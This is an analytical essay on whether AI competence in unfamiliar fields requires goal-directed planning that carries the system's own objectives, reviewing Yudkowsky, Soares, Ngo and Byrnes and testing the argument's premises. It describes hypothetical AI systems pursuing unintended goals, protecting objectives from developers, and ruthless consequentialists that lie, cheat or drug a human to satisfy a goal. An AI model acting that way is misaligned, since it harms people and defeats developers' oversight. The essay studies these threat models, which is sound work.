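# Does competence in unfamiliar domains require goal-directed planning that carries its objectives with it?

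## What does the argument claim, and what do its terms mean?

One argument in AI safety, the study of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might do harm and how to prevent it, concerns systems that do well in situations unlike those of their training. Training gave such a system no stored responses for these situations, the argument goes, so it has to predict what its possible actions would lead to and take the one whose result it ranks highest. Ranking results requires an objective, so the system must bring its objective into any unfamiliar situation where it is competent.

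If the argument is right, an AI that can work in any domain carries its objectives into all of them, including domains where its developers never checked what it pursues. If its objective differs slightly from the one they intended, they may see nothing wrong while it handles programming tasks and customer questions. The difference would remain when the system works in a laboratory or on a company's finances, where it might matter much more. If the argument is wrong, developers may be able to build very broadly capable systems that pursue only what a user asks for, and only while the task lasts.

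Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, gave a plain version of the argument in a November 2023 essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*. Long tasks, such as a new kind of large engineering project, run into surprises. A system that switched to a different target at every obstacle would seldom finish such a task, so a system that does finish them must keep returning to the same target. Soares calls this behaviour wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about feelings or inner states. He writes that nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. He also claims that the target need not be the one that training aimed at, though he admits to having even less argument for this.

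Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky use "want" in the same sense in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), according to the *Resources for Chapter 3* on its website. Another page there, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, applies the idea to medicine and treats the link between ability and drive as a matter of degree. An AI might cure Alzheimer's disease through some simple drug discovery, without much persistence or planning. A cure for cancer seems less likely to come that way. Soares and Yudkowsky think a cure for ageing would surely take a dogged and strategic system.

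### Policies, models and search

A small delivery problem can help define the terms. A courier has to get from depot A to customer D. The route through B takes 5 minutes (2 to B, then 3 to D), and the route through C takes 8 (5 to C, then 3 to D). One courier has memorised the turns on the route through B. Another has memorised no route, but she has a map with driving times and compares the routes to D before she sets off.

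A policy is a mapping from each situation a system may meet to the action it takes there. It can be a table of stored answers or involve a long calculation. Both couriers have policies, and these agree on ordinary days, when both drive through B. Someone who watched them only on those days could not tell them apart.

Many learned skills resemble the memorised route. *Consequentialist cognition*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of a rat finding its way through a familiar maze by repeating the turns that led to food last time. A program that has learned the video game Pong by trial and error may likewise have no model of what happens when it moves the paddle, and may repeat whatever won before. Both do well as long as the maze or the game stays the same.

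A world model is an internal representation from which a system can predict the results of actions. The courier's map serves as one for her, because she can predict from it that if she takes the C road she will be at C in 5 minutes. A world model can be crude and incomplete, and it need not look like a picture, as long as it yields predictions. It contains no preferences, just as the map doesn't mark D as a better place to be than B.

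Means-ends search introduces preferences, because it compares possible actions or plans by how well their predicted results serve an end. Suppose the world model predicts that plan p will lead from the present situation s to the outcome f(s, p), and that u assigns a score to each outcome. The search picks the plan with the highest u(f(s, p)). Writers on AI risk often call such thinking consequentialist, but they don't mean the moral theory of that name.

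The courier with the map could search in many ways. She could list every route and add up the minutes, or she could use backward chaining, which starts at the desired outcome and works back to the present. To be at D she must first be at B or C, and to be at either of those she must leave A by the right road, which she can do now. In Arbital's example, which spans several fields, a chess move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, the tournament pays prize money, the money rents a car, and the car goes to the supermarket for milk. A planner chaining backward would start from the milk and work out what has to happen just before each step.

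An objective, or end, is whatever a system ranks predicted outcomes by when it chooses, written as u in the formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person shows instrumental rationality by adopting suitable means to her ends, where a means is anything that has some chance of helping to bring the end about. Philosophers use "end" sometimes for an action and sometimes for a state of affairs. In the argument about AI, an end must be a state of affairs, such as the parcel's being at D. Suitable means can serve terrible ends. In the encyclopedia's example, a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war acts coherently when he presses the button he knows will start it.

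When predictions are certain, it is enough to rank the outcomes, for example by preferring 5 minutes to 8. When they are uncertain, as Arbital notes, the choice requires a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. Suppose that the way through B takes 5 minutes on nine days out of ten and 45 minutes on the tenth, when a bridge is up. A courier who wants the lowest average time should go through C, which takes 8 minutes, because the average through B is 9. A courier whose customer pays only for deliveries within 6 minutes should still go through B. Both couriers have the same map and the same odds, so their choices differ only because their objectives do.

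In this usage, the objective is also different from the score that developers use in training. Training on a score changes a system's behaviour, but the resulting system may rank outcomes by that score, rank them in some other way, or not rank them at all. For example, the courier who knows only the turns through B reaches D every day without comparing D with anything on the way.

### How new is a new situation?

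A novel domain is a kind of situation that a system's training did not include and in which nobody has tested its trained responses. The strength of the argument depends on how novel the domain is.

The mildest kind of unfamiliarity is a new instance of a familiar task, such as a cat photograph that an image classifier has not seen before, or the usual drive to D in unusual weather. A new task in a familiar field is more unfamiliar, as when a customer moves or a street closes in the town the courier knows. A new field is the most unfamiliar, as when someone asks the courier to draw up a hospital's staff rota.

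François Chollet, an AI researcher, drew a similar scale in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). His scale grades the abilities of systems and the one above grades situations, but the two line up fairly well. Local generalisation is the ability to handle new cases of a known task after seeing plenty of examples. Broad generalisation is the ability to handle a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. One of his examples is a household robot that can enter a random kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

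The argument is mainly about new fields. It applies only weakly to new instances of familiar tasks, because a system with enough examples can often handle those by their similarity to past cases. Success in an unfamiliar kitchen is therefore weak evidence about what success in an unfamiliar science would require.

Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developers too. Suppose the dispatcher expects roadworks and leaves a card in the van with instructions to go through C if the road from B is shut. The courier who knows only one route can now get past his first closed road, and an observer might credit him with planning, although the dispatcher did the planning a week earlier. Chollet calls the ability to cope with what neither the system nor its developer has met "developer-aware generalization". The distinction matters for any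 test of the argument, because success in a new field that someone prepared the system for does not show that competence in new fields takes search.

Novelty is also different from difficulty. A chess program that looks many moves ahead performs means-ends search, but the rules of chess never change, so Arbital counts it as a consequentialist over a narrow domain. The argument is therefore only that breadth requires search, since a system can search without being broad.

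### A closed road and a new destination

Now suppose the road from B to D is closed. The courier who memorised the turns drives to B, meets a barrier and has no stored response to it. He might wander through the side streets and, after some bad days, learn a new route. The courier with the map crosses out one road, compares the remaining routes and goes through C. She arrives in 8 minutes on her first attempt, although she has never driven that way.

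Her success depends on the map being accurate. If she has not heard of the closure, she too drives to B. There she corrects the map, searches again, and turns back to take the route through C. She reaches D after 12 minutes (2 out, 2 back and 8 for the other route). She is late, but she has recovered without any practice.

More memory would help her colleague, up to a point, because he could learn a route for every pattern of closures. In a town with 20 roads, each open or shut, the map needs 20 driving times, but there are 1,048,576 patterns, and he would need the right turns for each pattern and each customer. Many patterns would share a route, which shortens his list, but the list still grows quickly with the size of the town.

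Now the road reopens and the destination changes to E, which is 6 minutes from B and 2 minutes from C. The courier with the map calculates 8 minutes through B and 7 through C, so she takes the C road. She uses the same map and compares routes in the same way, so in the formula f stays the same and only u changes. The courier with the memorised turns still drives through B to D, the old destination.

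Psychologists have used a change of this kind to find out whether an animal is acting on a forecast or from habit. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then took the lever away, let the rats eat pellets freely and gave one group injections that caused nausea, until those rats refused the pellets. When the lever came back, it no longer delivered pellets. The injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although pressing had never made them ill. The usual explanation, which some psychologists dispute, is that the rats combined their knowledge that pressing brings pellets with their knowledge that pellets are now bad. In 1982 Adams tested rats that had earned either 100 or 500 rewards before the pellets lost their appeal. The rats with 100 rewards then pressed much less, while those with 500 pressed about as much as before. Practice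 had apparently turned a choice into a habit, so the same behaviour can come from search at one time and from a stored policy later.

The couriers' day shows that search over a model copes with changes that make a stored route fail. This favours the argument, because as situations become less familiar, a system that can predict and compare outcomes has an advantage that is hard to match by rote learning.

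The destination, however, is a separate input to the search. The dispatcher can give the courier D in the morning and E in the afternoon without changing the map or her skill in reading it. The General Problem Solver, an early AI program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1957, followed this pattern. It looked for a chain of steps from hypotheses to a desired conclusion, and the conclusion changed with the problem. A supplied objective comes from outside with each task, while a carried objective is part of the system and stays the same from task to task. The courier would have a carried objective if she routed every delivery past the harbour because she liked to look at the ships.

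Critics most often attack the argument at this point. They reply that if the task can supply the goals, a planner might be competent in every domain without pursuing any one goal in all of them. The courier with the map is not quite a pure example of this, because on both trips she preferred to take less time and did not need the dispatcher to tell her so.

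## Who has made the argument, and how do the versions differ?

The argument comes mostly from Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and from Soares and others who have worked or debated with him. Their versions differ in scope. The broadest possible version would be that every conceivable mind needs means-ends search to do well in unfamiliar fields. A single counterexample would refute it, such as an impossibly large table that lists the right action for every situation. A narrower version covers only minds with limited memory and computing power, which could not store such a table. A still narrower version covers only the minds that today's training methods will find first. Under this version, other designs may exist, but developers are unlikely to find them in time.

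### Intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization

In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed defining intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, where optimization means steering events towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, an essay from October of that year, he explained how to quantify optimization. If n of the N possible outcomes rank at least as high as the one the system reached, a random draw would do as well with probability n/N, and the system's optimization power is log2(N/n) bits.

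Suppose a hospital could fill next week's shifts in 1,024 ways, and the manager finds the rota that ranks highest. A random choice would do as well 1 time in 1,024, so she scores log2(1,024) = 10 bits. If three other rotas are just as good, a random choice would do as well 4 times in 1,024, or once in 256, and she scores 8 bits. Each extra bit halves the chance of doing as well by luck, so 20 bits corresponds to the best outcome in about a million.

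Counting this way treats all outcomes as equally likely when nobody steers, which is seldom true. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of several such measures, therefore includes a default, which is a probability distribution over what would happen if the system did nothing or took some standard action. Suppose last week's rota carries over unless someone changes it, and it happens to be the best one. A manager who leaves it alone scores 10 bits by simple counting but zero against the default.

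A reader's comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* likened the measure to a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one by chance alone. To use the score as evidence that an optimizer was present, one also has to know how likely the result would be with an optimizer. If every known manager reached 100 bits, a 10-bit rota would suggest that no manager had worked on it, even though a random draw would score that well only once in 1,024 times.

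A high score that luck cannot explain still doesn't show how the system achieved it. Evolution scores very well, since it produced bees that build hives and beavers that build dams, but it involves no forecasting. Variants arise in living animals, and those that reproduce persist. Yudkowsky accepted that evolution optimizes across many domains, but he put its intelligence at zero because it needs so many real trials. This is why the definition includes the word "efficient", and he suggested measuring efficiency by dividing optimization power by the resources a system uses. Blind drawing needs 1,024 tries on average to hit a one-in-1,024 rota, so a manager who finds it after five drafts has used far fewer tries than blind drawing typically would.

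"Cross-domain" excludes specialists. A bee builds hives but not dams, while a person who has watched bees and beavers might build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined hundreds of millions of moves per second, but only on the chessboard. Kasparov could have stopped it with very little optimization by knocking it off the table, because that lay in a domain Deep Blue could not represent or defend. Yudkowsky did not require a mind to cope with every logically possible world, since no method can. He thought people were general over roughly the processes that follow regular laws and are not too complicated, and he stressed that they can learn whole new fields in that range by observation.

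The definition requires a preference ordering, but the ordering can be implicit, and an observer can supply it to calculate the score. The system doesn't have to store a ranking or use the same one in every field. The hospital manager could rank rotas on Monday and lunch menus on Tuesday and do well at both. Efficiency connects the definition to search. To reach a good outcome in an unfamiliar field after only a few trials, a system has to rule out most options without trying them, and predicting their results is one way to do that.

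### The 2021 dialogue

On 5 and 8 September 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated how closely competence and goals are tied together, in a long text chat that Soares moderated. Ngo wanted to know whether AI systems could do much of alignment research before they became dangerous. He thought they might come to understand the world far better than people while being much less "agentic", by which he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them for a long time. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to present any one point from the exchange as his main argument, because what he says in such conversations depends on what the other person doubts.

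Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that hard intellectual work and effective action draw on the same deep problem-solving patterns. Human ancestors chipped handaxes and outwitted one another, and their descendants use the same brains to prove theorems. People have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they can design cars. He described the problems that call on these patterns as searches for an input whose result scores high, which is the structure of u(f(s, p)).

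Yudkowsky used driving as an analogy. A developer can train a system to drive red cars and refuse to drive blue ones. It is much harder to make a system that drives red cars very well but lacks the ability to drive blue ones, because the two skills are nearly identical. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, adjusts a network in many small steps that reduce its errors. Yudkowsky expected any such method that finds the patterns for red cars to also find nearly everything needed for blue cars, whether or not anyone wanted it.

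Yudkowsky gave a reason that does not depend on the car comparison. Hard problems break down into many subproblems, and one set of overlapping patterns that handles all of them is easier to find than a separate solution for each, so most ways of searching through possible networks will reach the general set first. The car comparison adds little, because a car's colour makes no difference to driving it, and Ngo doubted that proving theorems differs as little from, say, manipulating people. He said that people who do not know the mechanisms behind human abilities will tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that this bias exists, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any mind that can see can also hear.

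They also discussed what shallow competence looks like. Yudkowsky regarded GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a huge number of memorised shallow patterns. Ngo saw it as some evidence for his own view, since it could do various reasoning tasks without being very agentic. They roughly agreed that one could test for shallowness by giving a system an example slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails. Yudkowsky was tempted to predict that a successor to GPT-3 might know 27 × 18 but not the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. He then admitted that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had shown that the two abilities are quite close together.

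#### Theorems and experiments

Ngo's strongest example was mathematics. He imagined an AI that learns to prove theorems by solving problems set by an adversary, and far surpasses humans at it without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky accepted that this was possible, and that theorem proving would be much easier to separate from wider goals than other useful work. A computer can check a formal proof, so the AI does not need to explain itself to anyone, and a theorem need not be about anything on Earth. He thought a system might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, by combining a very wide memory for shallow patterns of proof with a very deep search. Something like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, could guide the search. He was not sure this would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out.

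Yudkowsky conceded that the system's goals might stay inside mathematics, not that it could be competent without search. The system he imagined would search very deeply, and he pointed out that human mathematicians aim at smaller theorems on the way to larger ones.

He thought science was harder to separate. People have to read and judge the results, and the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world. It may also have to design experiments, and searching for an arrangement whose results would distinguish one hypothesis from another is already means-ends search over real events. Analysing data that the AI had no part in producing, such as particle-collision records from the Large Hadron Collider, fell somewhere between mathematics and active science. Ngo thought such cases showed that modelling the world comes in degrees, from physics equations that are barely distinguishable from mathematics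 to people physically moving around in the world. Yudkowsky put more weight on which mental abilities a task requires than on how much the task uses them.

#### Why people might be a misleading example

Ngo argued that understanding and agency go together in people because of their history. A genome is too small to pass on what the parents know, so each child has to learn about the world from scratch, which favours general learners with strong drives. Human ancestors also spent their days surviving rather than solving mathematics problems, and their societies rewarded the pursuit of power. A neural network trained mainly to answer questions does not share this history. Yudkowsky accepted the points about the genome and survival, but rejected the conclusion that the main reason people want to take over the world is that doing so resembles what their ancestors did.

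In another example, Ngo imagined an AI trained on experiments that last hours or days. It would reason very well over those periods, but after a week or a month it would forget what it was doing, because training had never rewarded a longer memory. Yudkowsky replied with Transformer-XL, a language model which, as he recalled, trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and then coped with about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by this tenfold generalisation, and Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by a hundredfold one.

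Ngo also asked why an AI's basic aim might not be obedience instead of some outcome. Yudkowsky began his answer by contrasting a goal with a rule book. The world is complicated, so even a simple goal may call for complicated behaviour. A system that observes, predicts and searches can work out that behaviour as it goes, whereas an equally effective rule book would need a vast number of entries of the form "if you see this, do that". Ngo agreed that this makes consequentialist cognition valuable, but he had asked about an AI's top-level goal, and the advantage of search over rules does not rule out obedience there.

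#### A planner for hypothetical cases

On the second day, Ngo described a system that receives a goal and a real or hypothetical situation and writes a plan that would lead from the situation to the goal. He argued that such a planner reasons about consequences without trying to bring any of them about. In the terms of the delivery problem, it is given objectives but carries none of its own.

Yudkowsky thought the idea made sense and might make the system somewhat safer. But he doubted that training on hypothetical cases would reliably produce a system that cared only about hypothetical cases. He compared this to evolution, which selected people for reproduction without making them care about reproduction as such. He also said the planner would be one line of code away from something very dangerous, because somebody could feed it the real situation and carry out the plan it wrote. He thought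 the danger came from strong search for plans, whether or not the system doing the searching cared about the world.

Soares, summarising the dialogue a few days later, put this in terms of plans. A plan for a company that would bring its owner wealth and acclaim in almost any circumstances must include ways to notice competitors, respond to them and get back on course. Its steps must also fit together. If one step trades 5 oranges for 2 apples and the next trades 2 apples for 4 oranges, the plan wastes an orange. Soares compared a plan without such waste to a laser, whose light all travels in one direction. He added that the mathematics in favour of consistent plans does not determine what they should aim for.

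His account applies to any source of plans, even a time machine that hands them out. It therefore has the widest scope of the versions described here, but it tells us the least about the planner. A plan can steer firmly towards wealth even if its author has no interest in wealth, just as a chess teacher can write down a winning line for the opponent. Concluding that a capable AI has lasting goals of its own requires a further argument.

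#### "By default"

Yudkowsky repeatedly corrected summaries that made his claim sound more absolute than it was. When Ngo wrote that an AI able to solve very difficult tasks "will need to be able to" search in a general way, Yudkowsky objected that hardly anything is necessary across all possible designs. He said that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. He was worried about the first sufficiently powerful systems that methods like today's would produce, and about the short time before somebody else built a dangerous one.

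This makes his position harder to refute with a hypothetical safe design, but easier to test against the systems developers build. Some of his expectations from that time are specific enough to check. He suspected that just adding layers to models like GPT-3 would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the breadth of a human mind, because training such models did not reach deep enough patterns. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that a great many shallow patterns would add up to an AI that could engineer at the molecular scale without ever learning enough to see the bigger picture. Soares admitted that shallow pattern-learning had gone further than he expected, but still predicted it would not be enough.

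Near the end of the dialogue, Ngo objected that Yudkowsky relied too heavily on a single abstraction, as he had in an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson about AIs that improve themselves. Yudkowsky conceded that AI capabilities had since grown a lot without self-improvement. He also said he was not sure he could explain how he knew that skills in different fields come together by default. The dialogue supports the claim with comparisons, evolutionary history and a few facts about language models, but most of these are also compatible with Ngo's reading.

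### The book's version: training for success

In their 2025 book, Soares and Yudkowsky emphasize training. When developers train a system on whether it succeeds, each adjustment strengthens whatever in the system contributed to success. On hard tasks this tends to strengthen persistence, for the reason Soares gave in his 2023 essay on long tasks, and with it the search for ways around a problem. Nobody has to program these habits, and they are useful in every field because every field has obstacles.

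For example, a courier might start with no fixed way of working and earn a bonus for every parcel that arrives. Each day the town closes different roads. Remembering the usual turns helps the courier earn the bonus on some days, but going back to look for another way to the address helps on nearly all days. After enough deliveries, an observer could fairly say that the courier wants, in Soares's behaviourist sense, to get parcels delivered.

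The book's version concerns behaviour, so it does not depend on a precise definition of search. It also allows for degrees, as the medical examples on the book's website illustrate. It explains more than the car comparison does because it identifies the process that is supposed to create the drive.

Rewarding persistence within a task doesn't settle what goal, if any, carries over to the next. The courier earned his bonuses for reaching whichever address was on the slip, so he was trained to persist towards an address that changed several times a day. He might have learned to care about bonuses, about finishing deliveries, or only about the slip in his hand, and any of these would have earned him the same money in training. Soares's claim that the learned target need not be the one training aimed at is therefore separate from the claim about persistence. So is his "sharp left turn", the idea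 that at some point abilities spread far beyond training while alignment does not.

### Byrnes on imitation and consequentialism

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies "brain-like" AGI, treats language models differently. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he argues with a fictional optimist about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far surpasses people. By a ruthless sociopath he means a system that lies, cheats and steals whenever it benefits and does not care who lives or dies. The optimist objects that neither people nor language models are generally like that. Byrnes agrees, and tries to explain why language models are a poor guide to later AI.

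An AI that founds and runs innovative companies for years, or invents new branches of science, cannot do it by choosing actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the rare actions that work. Byrnes sees two explanations that work in practice. One is consequentialism, where the system has something like desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, produces such systems, as do planning algorithms that use a world model. The other is imitation, where a system learns to predict what a skilled person would do in many situations and then does that.

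Byrnes classes language models as imitators. He holds that nearly all their competence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, and little from later reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and most of the texts are written by people. Since most people are not ruthless, he argues, a system that imitates them is not ruthless by default either.

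Byrnes argues that systems that draw their power from consequentialism are different because they pursue the stated objective by any available means. An aim such as "it's good if the human is happy" turns into making as sure as possible that the human is happy, perhaps by drugging him. "It's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes does not mind this in a chess program. He also does not think consequentialism makes every possible design ruthless, because he regards people as consequentialists whom evolution made kinder by giving them social instincts. He says nobody yet knows how to build equivalent instincts into an AI, although a solution probably exists.

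Byrnes then describes two possible futures. In the first, language models keep getting most of their power from imitation, so they never get far beyond what people already know, and some other kind of AI reaches superintelligence. In the second, somebody finds a way to take language models far beyond human knowledge, which he thinks is possible only by giving them the full power of consequentialism. He expects the first, but he concludes that the resulting AI would be ruthless by default in either case.

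As evidence that people can do what imitators cannot, he points out that humanity has invented writing, science and industry since the Stone Age with much the same brains and no outside teacher. In reply to a commenter, he imagined leaving millions of language models in a sealed box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks today's language models could not make comparable progress. Something in the box would have to decide which new ideas to keep, and mistakes would pile up unless real consequences guided those decisions.

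#### The replies

Several commenters questioned whether imitation is that limited. One argued that people invent things, so a really good imitation of people would too, and that a group of people without long-term memory might manage it by keeping very careful notes. Byrnes answered that language models are good at imitating a person before and after a month of studying a subject but poor at imitating the change in between, and that notes would not make up for this. He imagined workers from before the invention of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, each replaced after an hour on the job. However good their notes, none would have time to absorb the new concepts well enough to add to them. The example is persuasive about such workers, but whether it applies to language models depends on how quickly they can absorb a new concept from a text, which can be measured.

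In another objection, a commenter said the list of two explanations left out other routes, including training a model on the best results of its own long reasoning and building ordinary software around many language models. Byrnes doubted that either would get as far as the sealed box requires. He argued that a model trained on its own reasoning also learns its own errors, and that software that stores whole new sciences in notes does not teach them to the model. He defended the short list by saying that if another approach plausibly led to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a fair reason to doubt that the list omits a known method, but it doesn't rule out an unknown one.

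A different commenter proposed learning only a world model and leaving planning to conventional algorithms, so that developers could try out a plan in the model before anyone acted on it. This is close to the courier's map with a replaceable destination. Byrnes replied that a useful world model would contain millions of unlabelled concepts, which people could not inspect quickly enough to compete with firms that skipped the inspection. He also thought that gaining any expertise involves reward-driven learning. For example, a mathematician who tries a method of proof without success becomes a little less likely to try it on similar problems.

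Some readers accepted that future systems would be consequentialist but doubted that they would be ruthless. One thought it more likely than not that developers could give a language model a decent character and keep reinforcing it while the model learned on the job, so that its existing values would influence what it learned next. Byrnes expected continued learning from results to dilute the effects of pretraining. Another reader pointed out that developers now use more reinforcement learning than they did when some of Byrnes's evidence appeared. Byrnes answered that reinforcement learning could take up a large share of the computing power without having a large share of the influence. He said he would definitely be confused if a company trained a system by reinforcement learning alone and it turned out not to be ruthless. He would probably be confused if a language model went through so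 much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language, and it still was not ruthless.

The table sets the versions side by side, with the scope each author gives his claim.

| Version | Date | What it claims | What the claim is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's definition | 2008 | Intelligence is the ability to reach preferred outcomes in many domains with few resources. | Efficient minds, by definition |
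| Yudkowsky in the dialogue (Ngo and Yudkowsky) | September 2021 | Very hard tasks in different fields draw on the same patterns, so a system that masters one comes close to mastering others. | What present training methods will find first |
| Soares's summary of the dialogue | September 2021 | A plan that works in many circumstances must keep correcting its course towards some target. | Plans from any possible mind, or from no mind at all |
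| Soares and Yudkowsky's book | 2025 | Training for success on hard tasks produces systems that behave as if they want things. | What training of the present kind tends to produce |
| Byrnes | February 2026 | Imitation cannot go far beyond human knowledge, and consequentialism can, with ruthlessness as the default. | Any known method that could reach superintelligence, whether or not it comes first |

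## What are the premises, and which of them are true by definition?

Yudkowsky, Soares and Byrnes don't number the steps of their reasoning, but most of what they say fits into five premises and a conclusion.

1. Doing well in a novel domain means choosing actions that training never rewarded there, so stored responses do not suffice.
2. Choosing well among such actions requires predicting their consequences.
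3. It also requires searching over actions and ranking the predicted outcomes by some end.
4. That end belongs to the system and does not arrive anew with each task.
5. The same end governs the system wherever it is competent.

Conclusion: a system's objectives travel with its competence.

Soares's "sharp left turn" depends on one more premise.

6. The ends that travel need not be the ones the developers intended.

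A premise is true by definition if the meanings of its words guarantee it, as they guarantee that no bachelor has a wife. No observation can count against such a premise, but we can't use it to predict what a particular system will do. A premise is empirical if some possible observation would count against it. Most of the six premises are true by definition on one reading and empirical on another.

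Premises 1 to 3 concern how a system chooses, while 4 and 5 concern where its goals come from and how far they extend. Critics who say the task can supply a planner's goals reject premise 4 but can accept the first three.

### From novelty to search

Part of premise 1 is true by the definition of "novel domain", since training can't have rewarded anything in a domain it didn't include. It doesn't follow that stored responses fail there. If the courier who memorised his turns moved to another town, the turns would be useless, but a habit of following signs to the centre and asking for directions at the station would get him to most addresses.

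Premise 1 is true by definition if a town where old habits work does not count as novel. But then nobody can tell whether a field is novel until systems without search have tried it and failed. Read as an empirical claim, the premise would be weakened if a system did well without search in a field for which neither its training nor its developers had prepared it.

The phrase "choosing well" in premise 2 is ambiguous. If it means choosing an action because it will probably work, prediction is part of the meaning. If it only means ending up with good results, trial and error will sometimes be enough. With enough time, the courier could drive down every street in the new town until he found the address. A surgeon facing an unfamiliar injury cannot use trial and error on the patient. The premise is therefore most plausible where trials are few and mistakes are permanent. It would be false if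 a system regularly succeeded in such cases on the first attempt without any internal information about what its actions would lead to.

Premise 3 adds comparison and ranking. A system could predict without comparing much, by forecasting the result of a single action and taking that action unless the forecast is bad. It would still have a standard for what counts as bad, and so would have some end, but it would hardly search. The rat experiments suggest a test for ranking. If a system did well in an unfamiliar field and its choices stayed the same when researchers made an outcome less desirable, it was probably not ranking outcomes there. Testing for comparison is harder and may require looking inside the system, because a system that weighed fifty options can make the same choice as one that considered a single option.

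### When competence means achieving goals

Premise 3 also becomes partly true by definition if "competence" means achieving goals in many domains, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 definition of intelligence. If a system achieves goals, some outcomes count as success and rank above the others, and we can know this without examining the system.

The drawback is that "end" no longer has to refer to anything the system uses. Suppose an observer calls the courier with the memorised turns competent because his parcels reach D. His record fits the goals of serving the customer, being at D and driving a certain sequence of streets. When the customer moves to E, the same route no longer satisfies all three, and the definition does not help to predict which goal he will follow.

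An observer can find a goal for any system, even a blender or a brick. She writes down what the system would do in every situation, then scores each course of events 1 if the system does exactly that and 0 otherwise. The system maximises this score perfectly.

A ranking of this kind does not support premises 4 and 5. Someone who starts from the definition and concludes that an AI will protect its objectives from its developers has changed the meaning of "end" from a ranking that fits the system's behaviour to one the system uses to choose. The argument about AI requires that the system uses such a ranking to choose, or at least that one fairly simple ranking will keep predicting what it does in new cases. Either claim could be false.

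### Whose end, and how far does it reach?

Whether premise 4 is true by definition depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The courier by herself gets D in the morning and E in the afternoon, but she and the dispatcher together form a firm whose end all day is delivering parcels. Similarly, if a language model's "system" includes the prompt and the scaffold (the surrounding program that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns), then any end named in the prompt belongs to the system. Few people would dispute premise 4 in this sense, but the end lasts only until the user asks for something else.

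On an empirical reading, premise 4 is the claim that a broadly competent system keeps some preferences when its supplied objective changes. Researchers could test this by giving one system many tasks with different and even opposite ends, then looking for preferences that appear in all of them, like the courier's detours past the harbour. If a broadly competent system showed none, premise 4 would be false of it. Finding some would support the premise, but they might be harmless. A preference for shorter trips, for example, would also count as a carried objective.

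Premise 5 is a separate claim, because a system could have carried ends without having the same one everywhere. A person may play chess without mercy and be generous to the same opponent at dinner. If a list counts as one end, one can always save the premise by joining the two into "win at chess and be kind at dinner". The premise is empirical only if it limits what counts as one end, for example by requiring that the end can be stated without naming the fields where it applies. A system that steadily favoured one outcome in programming and a conflicting one in laboratory work, with no common aim behind both, would then be a counterexample.

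An AI can also have several goals at once. A reviewer of Soares's 2023 essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* pointed out that an AI, like a person, might want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and that the wish for integrity might take priority whenever the two conflicted. This is compatible with premise 5 if both wishes apply in every field. The conclusion would then be less alarming, because the AI would bring its integrity to unfamiliar fields along with its drive to finish the task.

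Read literally, premise 6 is weak. "Need not" only denies that training guarantees the intended end, so a single system that learned a different one would make the premise true. The sharp left turn requires a mismatch to be likely, and Soares makes that stronger claim. He thinks it very unlikely that an AI's goal will be exactly the one its programmers intended, and expects a mix of things that were correlated with the intended goal in training. Like Yudkowsky, he compares this to evolution, and he adds that an alien observer might have thought early humans were trying to spread their genes, until humans invented birth control.

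Even the stronger claim is about an exact match, and developers might accept a near one. Evidence against the claim would be a long record of systems that kept to the intended goal far outside their training, especially where a close substitute would have led them to act differently.

### Three strengths of "requires"

In premises 2 and 3, the meaning of "requires" depends on which minds the argument covers. If it covers every conceivable mind, "requires" means logical necessity. If it covers only minds with limited memory and computing power, it means necessity under those limits. If it covers only the minds that current training will produce first, it means that training is likely to produce a mind with the required feature before an equally competent one without it.

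#### Logical necessity and the lookup table

A lookup table shows that competence does not logically require planning. Suppose a task lasts 30 steps, and at each step a system makes one of ten possible observations. The table has a row for every possible sequence of observations so far, and each row gives an action. If every action is right, the system does as well as the best planner, but it only looks up rows and never predicts or compares outcomes.

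There are 10^30 complete sequences, and adding the shorter ones brings the table to about 1.1 × 10^30 rows. A machine that filled in a billion rows a second would need about 35 trillion years to finish.

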